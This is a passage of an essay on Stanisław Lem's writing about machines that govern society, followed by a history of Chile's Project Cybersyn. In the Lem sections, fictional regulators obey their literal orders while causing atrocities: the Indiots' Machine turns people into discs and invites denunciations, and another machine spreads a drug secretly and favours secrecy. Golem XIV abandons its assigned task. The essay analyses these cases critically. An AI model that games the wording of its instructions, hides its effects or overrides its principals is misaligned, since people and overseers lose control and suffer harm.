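The arithmetic explains why the test finds nothing. If a is the share of the population with one mutation and b the share with the other, and the two occur independently, then the share with both is a × b. With b at 30 per cent, raising a from 10 to 80 per cent raises the share with both from 3 to 24 per cent. In the laboratory b is zero, so the product is zero however much of the medicine the animals swallow. (Lem makes both genes recessive, so in reality they would have to become common before much happened.)

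The scientists could have tested the two drugs together if they had thought of it. But in a country with 1,000 medicines on sale, there are 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible groups of three.

Lem insists that the machine is no cunning "electronic Satan" and has published all the information it has. After a hundred years, he says, people might find that the regulation that brought prosperity and full employment also gave every sixth child a short tail. Or they might have become less intelligent on average, because clever people are harder to regulate and the machine has reduced their number. No list of forbidden outcomes would have included the tails. Lem calls the exercise a *reductio ad absurdum* of the idea of a supreme regulator.

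### Would a better scientist do better?

Lem's machine finds correlations and does not look for causes, so the example may seem too easy. A few pages later he illustrates the problem with correlations by noting that the stars come out every evening when he starts to make scrambled eggs. A machine built to make the stars come out, using only this correlation, would make scrambled eggs.

It would soon discover its mistake, though, by making eggs at noon. A machine with the power to act can also experiment. It could distribute the tooth medicine in a randomly chosen half of the country's towns and compare the births. It would then know that the medicine reduces births, though not how. People often use medicines on this basis. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. So Lem's example works just as well with a machine that runs careful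 trials as with one that confuses correlation with cause.

A machine that could also trace the mechanism would discover the genes, but only if it looked. Its program would then oblige it to publish the discovery, and the advisers would presumably stop the medicine as they stopped the contraceptive. But a trial designed to count births wouldn't record tails, and no investigator, human or mechanical, can check every consequence of an action. Lem's case depends only on this limit, which is far harder to dispute than the claim that machines can't study causes.

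The problem is worse when the harm is delayed. In a note, Lem describes a "tortoise" designed by Ivakhnenko, a writer on technical cybernetics. It has no senses, only a gauge of how well its own parts are working, and it wanders until it finds a spot where they work well. It will move away from heat or vibration without knowing what they are. Lem points out that this method fails with radioactivity, because the damage appears later. A machine that learns from its mistakes has the same problem if a mistake takes a century to show.

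Lem cites thalidomide in support. A German company sold this sedative from 1957, many pregnant women took it for nausea, and thousands of children were born with severely deformed limbs before the company withdrew it in 1961. The case supports Lem on how badly people can misjudge a drug, but it also shows that they can detect the harm without knowing the mechanism. Two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, raised the alarm because they noticed that the mothers of these children had taken the drug. Lem leaves out this kind of monitoring, since his advisers test the medicine once and then apparently stop watching. If they kept records of who took what, they might catch the fall in fertility long before the end of the century.

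Another reply is to limit what the machine may do, which is easier than listing everything it must not cause. A machine that can only set taxes and credit can't put anything in the water, which rules out the first example. It can still spread a medicine by making it cheaper, so the second example remains. A regulator with fewer responses also leaves more disturbances uncorrected, under Ashby's law of requisite variety.

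Lem does not show that such disasters are likely. He argues that a machine could obey all its instructions and still produce an outcome almost nobody would accept, whereas a *reductio* in logic derives a contradiction. This refutes the view that good instructions and a human veto are sufficient. But he does not compare the machine with politicians, so his argument does not answer someone who thinks only that it would do less damage than they would.

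### Why it would be a bad ruler even if it worked

In "Cybernetics and Sociology", Lem gives three reasons why the machine fails. He starts by distinguishing between regulating an existing society and regulating one that researchers have designed. A machine that has to keep capitalism steady inherits its booms and slumps. It can only choose among states the system is able to reach, just as evolution can make animals larger or more agile but can't produce a whale as agile as a flea. Powerful people may also refuse the measure that would end the slumps. Lem imagines how Beer's mill owners would react if their artificial brain decided to nationalise the mill, or at least to halve their profits.

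If the owners declare private property untouchable, the regulator has fewer options, and force may be the only one that keeps society stable. Lem compares the result to a collapsing building held together with iron clamps, and says that tyranny, absolutism and fascism came about in this way. This is much too simple as history, but the underlying point is sound and applies beyond capitalism. A ruling party that won't let anyone touch its own position also leaves the economy's regulator with fewer options, and *Dialogues* had described a planned economy held together by very similar means.

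Lem's next reason is that people want to know what is happening to the society they belong to, whereas a cell in a body or a component in a machine needs only the information required for its own job. Telling people does not help the machine regulate society, and in the case of the water, secrecy does. Lem concludes that the machine will aim at various forms of cryptocracy, and that people should therefore not want a social equilibrium that depends on it.

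This goes further than his examples. The second machine operates without secrecy, and everyone can read about the campaign for better teeth. The public stays ignorant because nobody knows what the measure does. A law requiring publication would deal with most secrecy but not with this ignorance, which is the harder problem.

Lem adds that designing a society whose aims match those of its machine would not solve this for long, because people's aims would later change. A poor country might set the machine to produce as much food and coal as possible, but two generations later its citizens might prefer clean rivers and a shorter working week. The machine would treat their reluctance to dig coal as a disturbance and try to correct it. Lem says that a society can't escape the burden of deciding its own fate by handing that freedom to a regulator.

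Lem does not consider letting citizens vote on the target every few years. Such votes would answer much of this objection but not all of it, because a machine that can change how people marry, what medicines they take and even how intelligent they are also influences how they vote.

Finally, unlike an organism, a society can replace its whole system or alter it bit by bit. Cooperatives may flourish under capitalism without replacing it, but if enough important features change together, the system becomes a different one. A machine built to preserve the present system would resist such a change, while a machine allowed to replace the system would make the choice that people most want to make for themselves. People also want to choose their society's goals, such as exploring space or redesigning the human body. Lem concludes that rule by machine is "possible yet undesirable".

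Lem's views had shifted since *Dialogues* (1957), in which Philonous wanted no competing parties and accepted force against people who resisted the new order. In *Summa*, Lem argues that society should choose its own aims and that a machine should not rule even if it pursued those aims perfectly. Majewski finds in Lem's thought a utopian liberalism that assumes human beings are rational. Lem relies on that assumption here, since he says that society must decide but describes no parliament, vote or court through which it would do so.

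### Markets and ministries

Much of what Lem says about the machine is also true of institutions that people already live under. No one designed the market or can follow it in detail, and workers lose jobs and wages because of it every day. If being incomprehensible disqualified a regulator, it would disqualify the market too. Hayek, who was in the audience for Beer's talk in 1960, thought this opacity was a reason to leave the market alone. Hancock explains that, for Hayek, order arises from separate transactions too obscurely for anybody to have a working overview of an economy. According to Beer's diary, Hayek called Beer's approach to controlling companies a revelation. Hancock argues that Hayek, the free-marketeer, and Beer, the socialist, shared a philosophy of knowledge and control.

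The tooth-decay story could happen in a market without any governing machine, if two companies sold two drugs and people bought both. Something close to the fall in intelligence that Lem describes did happen. From the 1920s oil companies sold leaded petrol, and for decades the exhaust damaged the brains of children in cities all over the world.

Lem's machine, however, promotes the medicine because births are falling, so the stronger the medicine's hidden effect, the more the machine promotes it. By contrast, petrol companies did not sell more petrol because children were becoming less intelligent. Markets do occasionally behave like Lem's machine, as when cigarette companies sell more because nicotine is addictive. But a government can tax cigarettes or ban lead from petrol because it stands outside the market, whereas only the brake stands outside Lem's supreme regulator.

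Ministries are a closer match because they act on partial knowledge, keep secrets, and often bring back measures that parliament has rejected under another name. In *Science fiction a polityka*, a study of politics in Lem's work, Jarzębski (1983) observes that politicians can use special rights to set themselves apart from the people they govern, and that control over information is among the most important of these rights. Lem's readers in 1964 could imagine such control without a machine, since a censor had read his book before they did.

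But an official who hides something knows what it is. A journalist can get it out of him, a court can make him testify, and his successor can open the files. In the case of the tooth medicine, no one has anything to disclose. These ordinary ways of finding out fail when no one understands the machine, which is the strongest reason to treat it differently from a ministry.

In practice, the two are likely to work together. Wiener writes that people try to shift responsibility for a dangerous decision onto chance, onto superiors whose policies they can't question, or onto a machine they can't fully understand but presume to be objective. He mentions firing squads in which some rifles hold blanks. A minister with a machine no one understands can take similar comfort in saying that he did not choose to close the steelworks and that nobody is in a position to tell him he was wrong.

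### What Lem would allow

Lem approves of governments using machines for single tasks in the economy or administration, and for simulating social processes to learn how they work. He wants a "cybernetic sociology" rather than a theory of how to build machines that govern.

Lem gives only a sketch of this science. His sociologist would largely ignore the content of a society's rituals and beliefs, which interests anthropologists, and look for the feedback they produce. He thinks strange rules about marriage or food have nearly always protected stability by making people's behaviour less varied. Most societies, especially early ones, had far more prohibitions than stability required. Too few would also be harmful, so there must be a best amount, and researchers could look for it with more and more complex models. He does not expect them ever to arrive at a final formula.

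According to Jarzębski, Lem thought it feasible but immensely complicated to design societies that offer people decent conditions, and so distrusted crude recipes. Jarzębski thinks that Lem's experience of totalitarian rule in his youth contributed to this view. Lem's proposal in *Summa* is consistent with it. Scientists would still use black boxes as a training ground, a tool for questions too complex for people to answer alone, but "the decision itself, as well as the plan of action" would be left to people.

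Lem's proposal asks for more than a safety brake, which would let the machine's plan take effect unless somebody stopped it. Under his proposal, nothing happens until people have made their own plan. The minister would ask the machine what usually follows when a steelworks closes, compare the answer with other information, and then decide whether to close this one.

Such an arrangement probably would not last. Lem wants the machine for questions that people can't answer without it, so they will often be unable to tell whether its answers are right. After ten years of good advice, a minister who wrongly rejects a recommendation will lose his job, but he can blame the machine if he follows one that turns out to be wrong. Eventually he will ask the machine what to do instead of asking it for information. Competition adds to the pressure to follow the machine. Lem himself argued that a steel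 mill that has to consult a manager at every step is not properly self-regulating, and a country that debates each recommendation may similarly fall behind one that doesn't.

An advisory machine is safer when people can check its answers or compare them with those of a machine built by somebody else. It is also safer if officials still make some decisions without it, so that they remember how. Lem discusses none of these precautions, but in a note to a later chapter he does see a difficulty with machines that only supply information. Such a machine might offer hundreds or thousands of promising courses of action, each ruling out the rest. Lem writes that it can show what is achievable but not whether people should do it, and that they must not mechanise that choice. But no minister can read a thousand proposals, so someone or something has to cut them to about five first, and most of the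 decision is made at that stage.

Lem also leaves the limits of a single task vague. He says a developing society is free to gradually introduce "cybernetic rulers" in various fields, with "limited yet extensive power". Setting the price of coal, for example, is a single economic task, but in the Poland of 1964 it affected what nearly every factory could produce and what every household paid to keep warm.

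## Lem's stories about machines asked to bring order, 1950s to 1982

Ten years before *Summa Technologiae*, Lem published a comic story about a society that gives a machine full power and gets exactly what it ordered. He kept writing fiction on the subject for almost thirty years. He argued in his essays that nobody could foresee everything a governing machine would do, and his stories show someone wording the order for such a machine and other people living with the result.

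### The Twenty-fourth Voyage, 1954

Ijon Tichy, whom Lem wrote about for decades, is a space traveller who tells tall stories like Baron Münchhausen's. According to Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy*, his Twenty-fourth Voyage first appeared in 1954 in the collection *Sezam i inne opowiadania*. Tichy lands on a planet where shiny discs, up to half a metre across, lie in geometrical patterns over whole continents. The cities are empty. Outside a glittering palace he finds a few surviving inhabitants, called Indiots, and one of them tells him what happened.

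The Indiots were once divided into priests, owners and workers. Then an inventor built New Machines that could run the factories alone, and the workers lost their wages and starved while unsold goods piled up. (Philonous predicts much the same for capitalism in Dialogue VII.) Tichy asks why they didn't make the factories common property. The Indiot he is talking to is horrified, because under their supreme law of free civic initiative nobody may be forced, or even persuaded, to do anything, and the owners wished to keep their factories. The council considered giving the workers a share of the profits, but the archpriest objected that free gifts would degrade their souls. It also spent four months debating whether the inventor had broken the law, until the archive burned down and none of the members could remember which side they had taken. With hungry crowds outside the warehouses, the council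 decided that no Indiot was objective enough to solve the problem and told the inventor to build an objective machine to do it.

*Diarios de las estrellas* (Lem, 1979), Jadwiga Maurizio's Spanish translation, calls the machine a *Máquina de Gobernar*, almost word for word Dubarle's expression. The inventor asks how the Machine should act, and the council replies that it must not command or forbid anything, only make proposals that citizens are free to refuse. He points out that this covers its methods and asks about its purpose. The council answers that it wants perfect and absolute order. As he is leaving, one of the owners adds that the Machine's actions should also be agreeable, even to people of refined taste.

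The Machine starts with something close to Keynes's remedy for a slump. It sends out small black robots that politely buy everything in the warehouses. They dress in brocade, oil their joints with face cream and shed synthetic tears over the sad parts of novels. The stocks are gone in a week, which delights the owners but leaves the workers no better off, because the council's order did not mention feeding them.

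Next the Machine builds the palace and announces that anyone who wishes may come in and enjoy what is there. Robots hand round food and bands play marches. Over fifteen days millions of Indiots walk in, and none comes out. When somebody shouts that it is a trap, the last few hundred run away and nobody stops them. The following night, scouts see discs falling out of an opening in the back wall. The council summons the inventor, but his son comes instead, rolling his father, who is now a large transparent disc. The son says that his father followed the instructions exactly and knew no more than the council about what the Machine would do, as he showed by being one of the first to go in.

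The Machine is irritated when the council complains. It says that Indiots are badly made, with limbs sticking out in all directions, and wander about and stop to look at flowers and clouds. It argues that as discs they will last for centuries and it can arrange them symmetrically. It insists that it has broken no law.

| What the council wanted | What the Machine did |
|---|---|
| Perfect and absolute order | Turned the Indiots into durable discs and laid them out in symmetrical patterns |
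| Proposals only, with no commands or force | Opened the palace to anyone who wished to enter, and let the rest run away |
| Impartial decisions | Offered entry to every class, and took its own inventor among the first |
| Actions pleasing to refined taste | Provided music, refreshments and a beautiful building |
| The Indiots to go on living (never stated) | Nothing |

The council asked for "perfect order", but it wanted the workers to stop threatening the owners while the owners kept everything they had. By the measure that Conant and Ashby published sixteen years later, the Machine is an excellent regulator, because a disc never does anything unexpected. A rule against killing would not have helped much, since a machine could also keep people alive and motionless in rows. Each extra rule excludes only one bad way of carrying out the order, so the council would have had to think of them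 all.

The rule about proposals fails for another reason. The crowds entered the palace freely but did not know what it was for, so their freedom to refuse did not protect them.

Lem then adds a second disaster that has no equivalent in *Summa*. The surviving priests and owners discuss the Machine's defence and accept it with some relief. They reason that the rebellious workers are gone, the Machine is responsible, and they themselves need only stay away from the palace. The Machine then proposes that anyone who would like a neighbour, brother or friend to become a disc tell the robots, who will come and fetch him.

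By morning hardly anyone is left. This doesn't require much hatred. Suppose an owner has fifty acquaintances, and each has only a 5 per cent chance of reporting him. The chance that all fifty leave him alone is 0.95⁵⁰, or less than 8 per cent. He can improve his odds by reporting the most dangerous ones first, but they can work this out too. The Machine gets its result by changing what people have to fear from each other. It still gives no orders, and its robots drag people away only when a citizen asks them to.

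Tichy asks why nobody rebelled. The Indiot furiously replies that there can be no injustice where the law proclaims supreme liberty. The palace doors open while he is still explaining, and he runs inside with the others. The Machine invites Tichy to follow, but he replies that he is not an Indiot, and leaves.

### Eden, 1959

*Eden* also depicts a governed society, but its governor is not visible. Six men from Earth crash on a planet and find graves full of bodies and an automatic factory that makes objects and then destroys them. They slowly learn that the rulers had tried to replace the population with a genetically improved one. The experiment failed, and the government is now killing the people the experiment produced.

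The inhabitants can't easily discuss this. Jarzębski (1977) explains in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary* that the rulers remain entirely unknown and hold power by distorting or blocking information. They have removed some expressions from the language, so that the failed mutants are officially "sick persons" and nobody can refer to the geneticists' mistake. The government even denies its own existence. Lem calls the technique procrustics, after Procrustes, the robber of Greek legend who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit the bed.

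The government in *Eden* keeps its population stable and obedient, since people can't petition, overthrow or replace a government that officially doesn't exist. But they also can't tell it that an experiment has gone wrong if they have no word for the experiment. They are in the same position as the passengers of Lem's captain who bans seasickness. Jarzębski sees the novel as an illustration of the *Dialogues*.

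The visitors consider freeing the planet by force. One of them objects that they know its people only through a translating computer, and that liberation would begin with killing. Soon, he argues, they would be killing only to protect their own retreat, or killing people for resisting their help. They repair the ship and go home. Only two years earlier, Philonous had accepted force against opponents of a new order, so Lem was already taking the case against force more seriously.

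### Trurl and Klapaucius

*The Cyberiad* (1965) is a book of comic tales about Trurl and Klapaucius, two robots who can build practically anything. Their difficulties begin before they start building because, as Barnouw (1979) observes in *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds*, they think they already know what happiness is and need only work out how to produce it. They can't accept that a complex society will do things its designer did not expect.

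"Altruizine", one of these tales, is about a drug that makes everybody feel what the people nearby are feeling. A well-meaning hermit tests it on a population, expecting people who share each other's pain to help each other. But someone who feels his neighbour's toothache can stop it either by taking him to a dentist or, more quickly, by driving him out of range. In ordinary life, sympathy usually leads to kindness because people who feel it also care what happens to the sufferer, but the drug supplies only the feeling.

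In "Kobyszczę" (1971), known in some translations as "Experimenta Felicitologica", Trurl tries to manufacture happiness. He first builds a device that takes delight in whatever it looks at. If the aim is to produce as much happiness as possible, the device succeeds, and Trurl could produce more by building more of them. But a being that is equally pleased by everything has no reason to prefer a good world to a bad one. Trurl then designs whole miniature societies, and these fail too.

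Trurl had already built one such society for somebody else in *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection*. Two kingdoms have thrown out the tyrant Excelsius, who sits bored on an asteroid and demands that Trurl put him back on a throne. Trurl won't give him real subjects, so he builds him a tiny kingdom with castles, armies, informers, conspirators and "a pinch of prophets and seers, and one messiah". Excelsius can oppress this population as much as he likes, apparently without hurting anyone.

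Klapaucius asks how Trurl knows that. The little subjects plead, suffer and die just as large ones do, and Trurl's excuse is weaker because he made them behave that way in every detail. Barnouw thinks Trurl knew how they behaved but found them too small and alien to take seriously. Trurl and Klapaucius hurry back to free the subjects and find that the kingdom has grown into an industrial civilisation with mushroom clouds. Its people have shot Excelsius into orbit, where he circles the asteroid as a moon.

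In *Summa*, Lem recommended using machines to simulate societies, which he considered safer than letting machines govern. The "Seventh Sally" suggests a limit to this advice, because a simulation detailed enough to show how people would suffer under a bad policy might contain someone who actually suffers.

In *Golem XIV* (1973, expanded in 1981), the American military builds a machine to help fight wars, but as its intelligence increases, it finds military thinking logically inconsistent, loses interest and does not carry out its order. Instead, it lectures visitors on the place of human beings in evolution, and eventually stops communicating, for reasons nobody knows. A machine able to see what was wrong with the Indiots' order might also have refused it, though refusing would not have fed their starving workers.

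### Life inside the ethicsphere, 1982

Lem's most careful fictional treatment of the subject is *Wizja lokalna* (1982), usually called *Observation on the Spot* in English. Its regulator carries out a sensible order and mostly succeeds. Tichy travels to Encja, a planet of intelligent birds divided between two hostile states, Kurdlandia and Luzania. Machines produce everything the Luzanians need and leave them with little to do. Luzania has filled its surroundings with microscopic logical devices called *bystry*, from a Polish word for quick or clever, which together form the ethicsphere. *Betryzacja i etykosfera* (Kobiela, 2022) quotes the novel's description of its purpose, which is to rid society of "crime, vice, poverty, disasters and all other evil". The ethicsphere is supposed to make wrong acts physically impossible, so that a Luzanian can no more stab his neighbour than walk through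 a wall.

The director of the responsible institute asks Tichy to slap him. Tichy swings, and his jacket sleeve stiffens like a metal pipe. It goes limp when he gives up. The director explains that an intention to attack releases adrenaline, tightens the muscles and alters the electrical charge of the skin, all of which the devices can detect. Tichy takes off his jacket, and his shirt begins to stiffen. The director warmly encourages him to remove that too. Bare to the waist, Tichy tries again, and the floor becomes so slippery that he falls.

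The devices also cushion collisions, break down poisons and treat disease, and even offer a kind of immortality. The ethicsphere avoids most of the faults Lem had found in other regulators. The planners in *Dialogues* corrected a shortage months late, but in the ethicsphere an attacker's sleeve responds before the blow lands. No central office has to collect information and send back orders. The system is close to the network of small automatic loops that Philonous had wanted in 1957, and Lem now asked whether anyone would enjoy living in it.

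Many Luzanians dislike living under the ethicsphere. Some travel to Kurdlandia, which has no such devices, to be in natural surroundings. Others kidnap Tichy and try to kill him. They have nothing against him, but they hope the ethicsphere will fail to protect a visitor from another planet. Years without a murder show only that the system can handle Luzanians, and nobody has tested it on an outsider.

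In the novel, a computer simulating the philosopher Bertrand Russell makes the main objection to the ethicsphere. It describes the ethicsphere as a huge number of small individual prisons, or invisible straitjackets, and says that every sufficiently powerful drive towards universal happiness ends in building jails. Another character asks whether it isn't better when nobody can turn anybody into a lampshade, an allusion to the Nazi camps. The character admits that some people will be very unhappy if they can't make others unhappy, but says they should be unhappy.

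Kobiela also finds the comparison with prison unconvincing, because a Luzanian, unlike a prisoner, can go where he wants and loses only the ability to succeed in an attack. That seems right for murder, but somebody has to decide what else counts as an attack. Lem expected the devices to get better at telling an assault from sport or sex. He mentioned a malicious rumour that he had ruined people's love lives, because anyone too vigorous in bed would be tied up by his own pyjamas. He recommended taking them off, but Kobiela points out that this would not help, because the devices are also in the air.

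The ethicsphere doesn't make anyone good either. In *Filozofia przypadku*, a theoretical work, Lem complained that it compels people from outside and not through a morality they have made their own. He had raised the reverse problem in *Return from the Stars* (1961), where a compulsory medical procedure removes people's aggression and, with it, most of their willingness to take risks. Luzania leaves its citizens' characters unchanged, so they can go on hating each other, but to no effect. The critic Łukasz Kucharczyk thinks this may be morally worse, and points to a scene in which children in a sandpit try to hurt each other and can't.

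Kobiela argues that both inventions are about safety and that critics are wrong to judge them as moral education. A seat belt likewise protects the driver without improving his character. But safety from assault is a narrow aim. The devices detect signs of rage in the attacker and fear in the victim, and an official may show neither while signing an order that puts two thousand people out of work. The devices might also fail to stop the contraceptive in the drinking water, since nobody involved is angry and the chemical isn't a poison.

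It is also hard to tell how much of the Luzanians' misery comes from the ethicsphere, because they are idle and have a peculiar political system and a hostile neighbour. Kobiela notes that a proper thought experiment would change one thing at a time, which novels rarely do. Lem called synthetic goodness highly suspect but declined to give a verdict. He thought nobody could say in the abstract whether people should accept such care.

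### Satire on communist rule

Readers in the Polish People's Republic knew from experience that a government could hide its mistakes, and some critics have read Lem's stories as political satire. Jarzębski lists the story of the Indiots among Lem's "gorgeous political satires", together with the Thirteenth Voyage, in which the authorities of the planet Pinta require people to live in water like fish.

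Some of the allusions are clear. Lem.pl's *Tale of the Three Storytelling Machines of King Genius* identifies Malapusticus Pandemonius, a character in *The Cyberiad*, as Karl Marx, renamed to get past the censor. When people put his social theories into practice, the result is "chaos and carnage". *Eden* also fits the political reading well. It has forbidden words, secret killings and leaders nobody can hold responsible, and Lem published it three years after the thaw began.

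The Twenty-fourth Voyage fits less well. Its villains are factory owners who would rather let workers starve than share the profits, and priests who tell the hungry that suffering is good for them. Tichy proposes common ownership as the obvious solution. These politics would have suited a censor in 1954 well. Kukulak finds in *Błąd pomiaru przesunięcia ku czerwieni* that Lem's science fiction from before the thaw includes dark stories set on the capitalist side of the Iron Curtain, and this one could belong with them if it took place on Earth.

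Private ownership does not explain the night of denunciations, when sons hand over their fathers. Stalin had died only the year before, and people in Poland knew that a neighbour's report could bring the police to the door. Lem may have included the scene for readers who would recognise it, or he may simply have followed the Machine's logic to the end. Either way, the scene resembles a police state more than a market, so the second half of the story gives some support to reading it as an attack on communism, though the first half gives very little.

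By the time of *Observation on the Spot*, Lem was openly mocking both East and West. In a passage Kobiela quotes, he described the novel as an allegory of relations between the two and a picture of a liberal society that grows synthetic ethics to prop up its failing morals. The ethicsphere is therefore part of his satire of the West. Glinter's *The World According to Stanislaw Lem* quotes a 1977 letter in which Lem imagines one country that permits people to eat small children in front of their mothers, and another that permits them to eat anything, where most turn out to eat shit.

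Other critics think political satire is too narrow a category. *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* (1961) takes place in a sealed underground Pentagon where everyone spies without knowing why. Rothfork (1984) agrees that Lem makes fun of capitalism there, but argues that if this were all, Lem would probably have offered an alternative such as Marxism or Christianity. Rothfork thinks the real target is technique that continues after people have forgotten its purpose. Jarzębski reads the novel as being about the secret services on the surface and, underneath, about anyone who looks for a meaning in the world.

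A satirist can still be right about machines. The Indiots' council makes a mistake in wording an order, and a capitalist board or a communist ministry could make the same one. But the story is not evidence that a real machine would behave this way, since Lem chose the ending. He did intend at least some of his fiction to be about the future. He said that *Observation on the Spot* dealt with problems humanity would one day really have to solve, and that in a novel he had to present them as something that had already happened somewhere.

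## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971 to 1973

Eleven years before *Observation on the Spot*, Chile's government set out to manage its economy using cybernetics. Salvador Allende, a Marxist, had won the presidency in 1970 with little more than a third of the vote, and his government was taking over banks, mines and factories faster than it could find people to run them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with a senior post at CORFO, the state development corporation in charge of the takeovers, wrote to Stafford Beer in England. Flores had read Beer's books and wanted to apply their ideas to a whole country. Beer replied that he would give up any of his retainer contracts for the chance.

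Beer wrote the fullest account by a participant, four chapters on Chile in the second edition of *Brain of the Firm* (1981). The historian Eden Medina, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), tells the story as two linked experiments, Allende's peaceful socialism and Beer's computer system, neither of which Chile completed.

Beer landed in Santiago on 4 November 1971 and worked with Flores's group for eight days. On the evening of the 12th he explained their plan to Allende, who wanted to be sure it would decentralise decisions, involve the workers and reduce bureaucracy. Allende told him to go ahead quickly. Under the plan, a first working version was due by 1 March 1972.

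### Five jobs in every organisation

The plan was based on the Viable System Model, Beer's theory of what an organisation must do to survive. It divides the work into five jobs, which Beer called Systems One to Five. Raúl Espejo, who managed the project in Chile, used plainer names for them in *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations* (2015). The table applies his names to an imaginary company with three cotton mills.

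| System | Espejo's name | In the cotton company |
|---|---|---|
| One | Implementation | The three mills spin and weave |
| Two | Coordination | A shared timetable stops the mills from all ordering cotton in the same week |
| Three | Cohesion | Head office divides money and machinery among the mills |
| Four | Intelligence | A planning group follows prices, fashions and new technology |
| Five | Policy | A board decides what the company is for |

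Beer thought many organisations neglect System Four. The people at the top then spend their time on System Three's daily problems, and the organisation goes from one crisis to the next.

The same five jobs recur at every level. Each mill has its own timetable, management and plans, so it is a viable system inside the company. The company is part of the textile sector, which is part of a branch of industry, and industry is part of the nation. Beer wanted each level to interfere with the one below only as much as was needed to hold the whole together.

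When Beer drew the model for Allende, he built it up from System One and was about to explain that System Five was the president when Allende leaned back and said, "at last, *el pueblo*", the people. Beer told this story for the rest of his life. The model does not specify who should fill System Five. It requires somebody to set policy, and that could be a dictator as well as an electorate. Ashby had shown that whoever sets the target of a perfect regulator controls the outcome.

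### Daily figures by telex

Beer estimated that even rich countries waited nine months on average for a full picture of their own economies. By then, he said, most decisions were out of phase with events. Lem had identified the same problem in *Dialogues*, where late corrections enlarge the swings they are meant to remove. Beer's remedy was to collect figures from the factories every day.

Chile could not afford to put a computer in every factory. Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that the national computer centre owned four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and offered Beer time on only one. Beer's team used an IBM 360/50 and later moved the work to a Burroughs 3500 that was almost idle. Imported equipment was also hard to buy because the United States was cutting off credit and aid to Chile.

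As a cheap substitute, the team used telex machines, which send typed messages over a telephone or radio link. The state telecommunications company had 400 in storage that an earlier government had bought in the 1960s and never installed. Existing microwave and radio links could connect them along the length of the country. Beer called this network Cybernet, and the team set it up in four months, as planned.

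Research teams then visited the factories to decide what to measure. They charted each factory's production process, with boxes and lines sized to show how much material passed through. From the chart they chose ten or a dozen quantities, such as stocks of raw material, the output of a bottleneck, or the share of employees who had come to work. Beer hoped that absenteeism would be a rough measure of unhappiness.

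### One indicator, from the kiln to the minister

Suppose that one of these quantities is the daily output of a cement kiln. (The steps here follow Beer's account, but the figures are invented.) The research team and the workers' committee agree on two numbers for the computer to store. Capability is what the kiln could produce now with its present equipment and supplies, say 500 tonnes. Potentiality is what it could produce if the company invested in it and removed the obstacles, say 625 tonnes. Each day a clerk telexes the actual output, normally about 450 tonnes, and the computer calculates three ratios:

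productivity = actual / capability = 450 / 500 = 0.90

latency = capability / potentiality = 500 / 625 = 0.80

performance = productivity × latency = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

Low productivity suggests a problem in the daily running of the kiln, and low latency suggests a need for investment. Because every measure is a ratio, one program can handle cement, cotton and absenteeism.

The ratios also give some protection against misreporting. If the committee claims that the kiln can make only 450 tonnes, productivity rises to 1, but latency falls to 0.72 and performance stays the same. However, understating potentiality does raise performance, and the computer cannot detect that. It also cannot detect a false output figure, which managers in a planned economy often had reasons to send.

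One Monday the kiln produces only 400 tonnes, and productivity drops to 0.80. The Cyberstride software first compares this figure with a sample of about sixty earlier values to check that it is plausible. It then has to determine whether the drop is chance, a single bad day or the start of a lasting change.

For this, Cyberstride used a Bayesian method, which gives each explanation a probability and revises the probabilities as new figures arrive. Two statisticians, Harrison and Stevens, had published it in December 1971. One of Beer's programmers at the London office of Arthur Andersen, a consulting firm, telephoned him about their paper. Beer stayed up reading it, and the next day the team scrapped the mathematics it had already agreed on.

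As a simplified example, suppose that each day has a 1 per cent chance of starting a lasting fall and a 4 per cent chance of a one-day mishap, and that either produces a low figure. On the remaining days, random variation produces a low figure 2 per cent of the time.

| Low figures in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a lasting fall has begun | 14% | 75% | 98% |

After one low figure, a mishap is still the most likely explanation. But two mishaps in a row are rare, so a second low figure makes real trouble much more likely. If the program sounds the alarm on Tuesday, it will be wrong one time in four. Waiting until Wednesday makes it rarely wrong but loses a day. Cyberstride also allowed for other possibilities, including a gradual slide, and became more sensitive when the figures were hard to interpret. It made forecasts too, so managers could act before the trouble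 became serious.

Suppose the alarm goes off on Wednesday. The computer alerts only the cement works. The research team and the workers have already agreed how long the works should need to fix such a problem, say five days. If the ratio has not recovered by then, the computer automatically alerts the next level up. Beer called this an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, because like pain it draws attention to a problem without showing the cause.

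| Day | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|
| 3 | The cement works |
| 8 | The enterprise that runs it |
| 13 | The committee for its sector |
| 18 | The construction branch |
| 23 | The Minister of Economics |

Beer said it would be a disgrace if a signal from a plant ever reached the minister, because four levels of management would have failed. He made the alert automatic because managers may be too proud, lazy or corrupt to ask for help. He recognised that it could become oppressive, so he wanted the workers to agree to the time limits. If officials could cut a five-day limit to zero, the same program would report every bad day to the people above.

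The alert contains no instructions. The kiln may need a spare part that Chile has no dollars to import, and the minister still has to decide whether to buy it and what to go without.

### What was working by the coup

The first version of Cyberstride ran in March 1972, as planned, but it was a temporary program with many shortcuts. In May the team needed a week of scarce computer time to process eight series of figures. By July the program was routinely processing thirty indicators, enough for about three factories. The first printout from the permanent version is dated 11 November 1972.

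Beer also writes that by about October 1972 some 70 per cent of the state-run industrial economy, or about 400 enterprises, was using the system through the telex network. This is hard to reconcile with the thirty indicators of July, since 400 enterprises with ten indicators each would have had 4,000. Perhaps most of them sent messages by telex, while the software monitored far fewer.

The economic simulator, CHECO (for "Chilean economy"), was less advanced. It used DYNAMO, a programming tool from MIT for simulating systems with many feedback loops. Beer disliked the standard planning method, which used fixed tables of what each industry bought from the others, because Allende's government was trying to change those relationships. With a simulator, officials could add a feedback loop or alter an investment and see what the model predicted for the following years. By September 1972 the team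 had an experimental model covering national income, inflation and foreign exchange.

The team did not trust CHECO's results, mainly because the national statistics were out of date, some more than others. Beer wanted to feed in the daily factory figures and rerun a ten-year forecast every day, but this never happened. CHECO was still producing results in December 1972, but work on it almost stopped soon afterwards.

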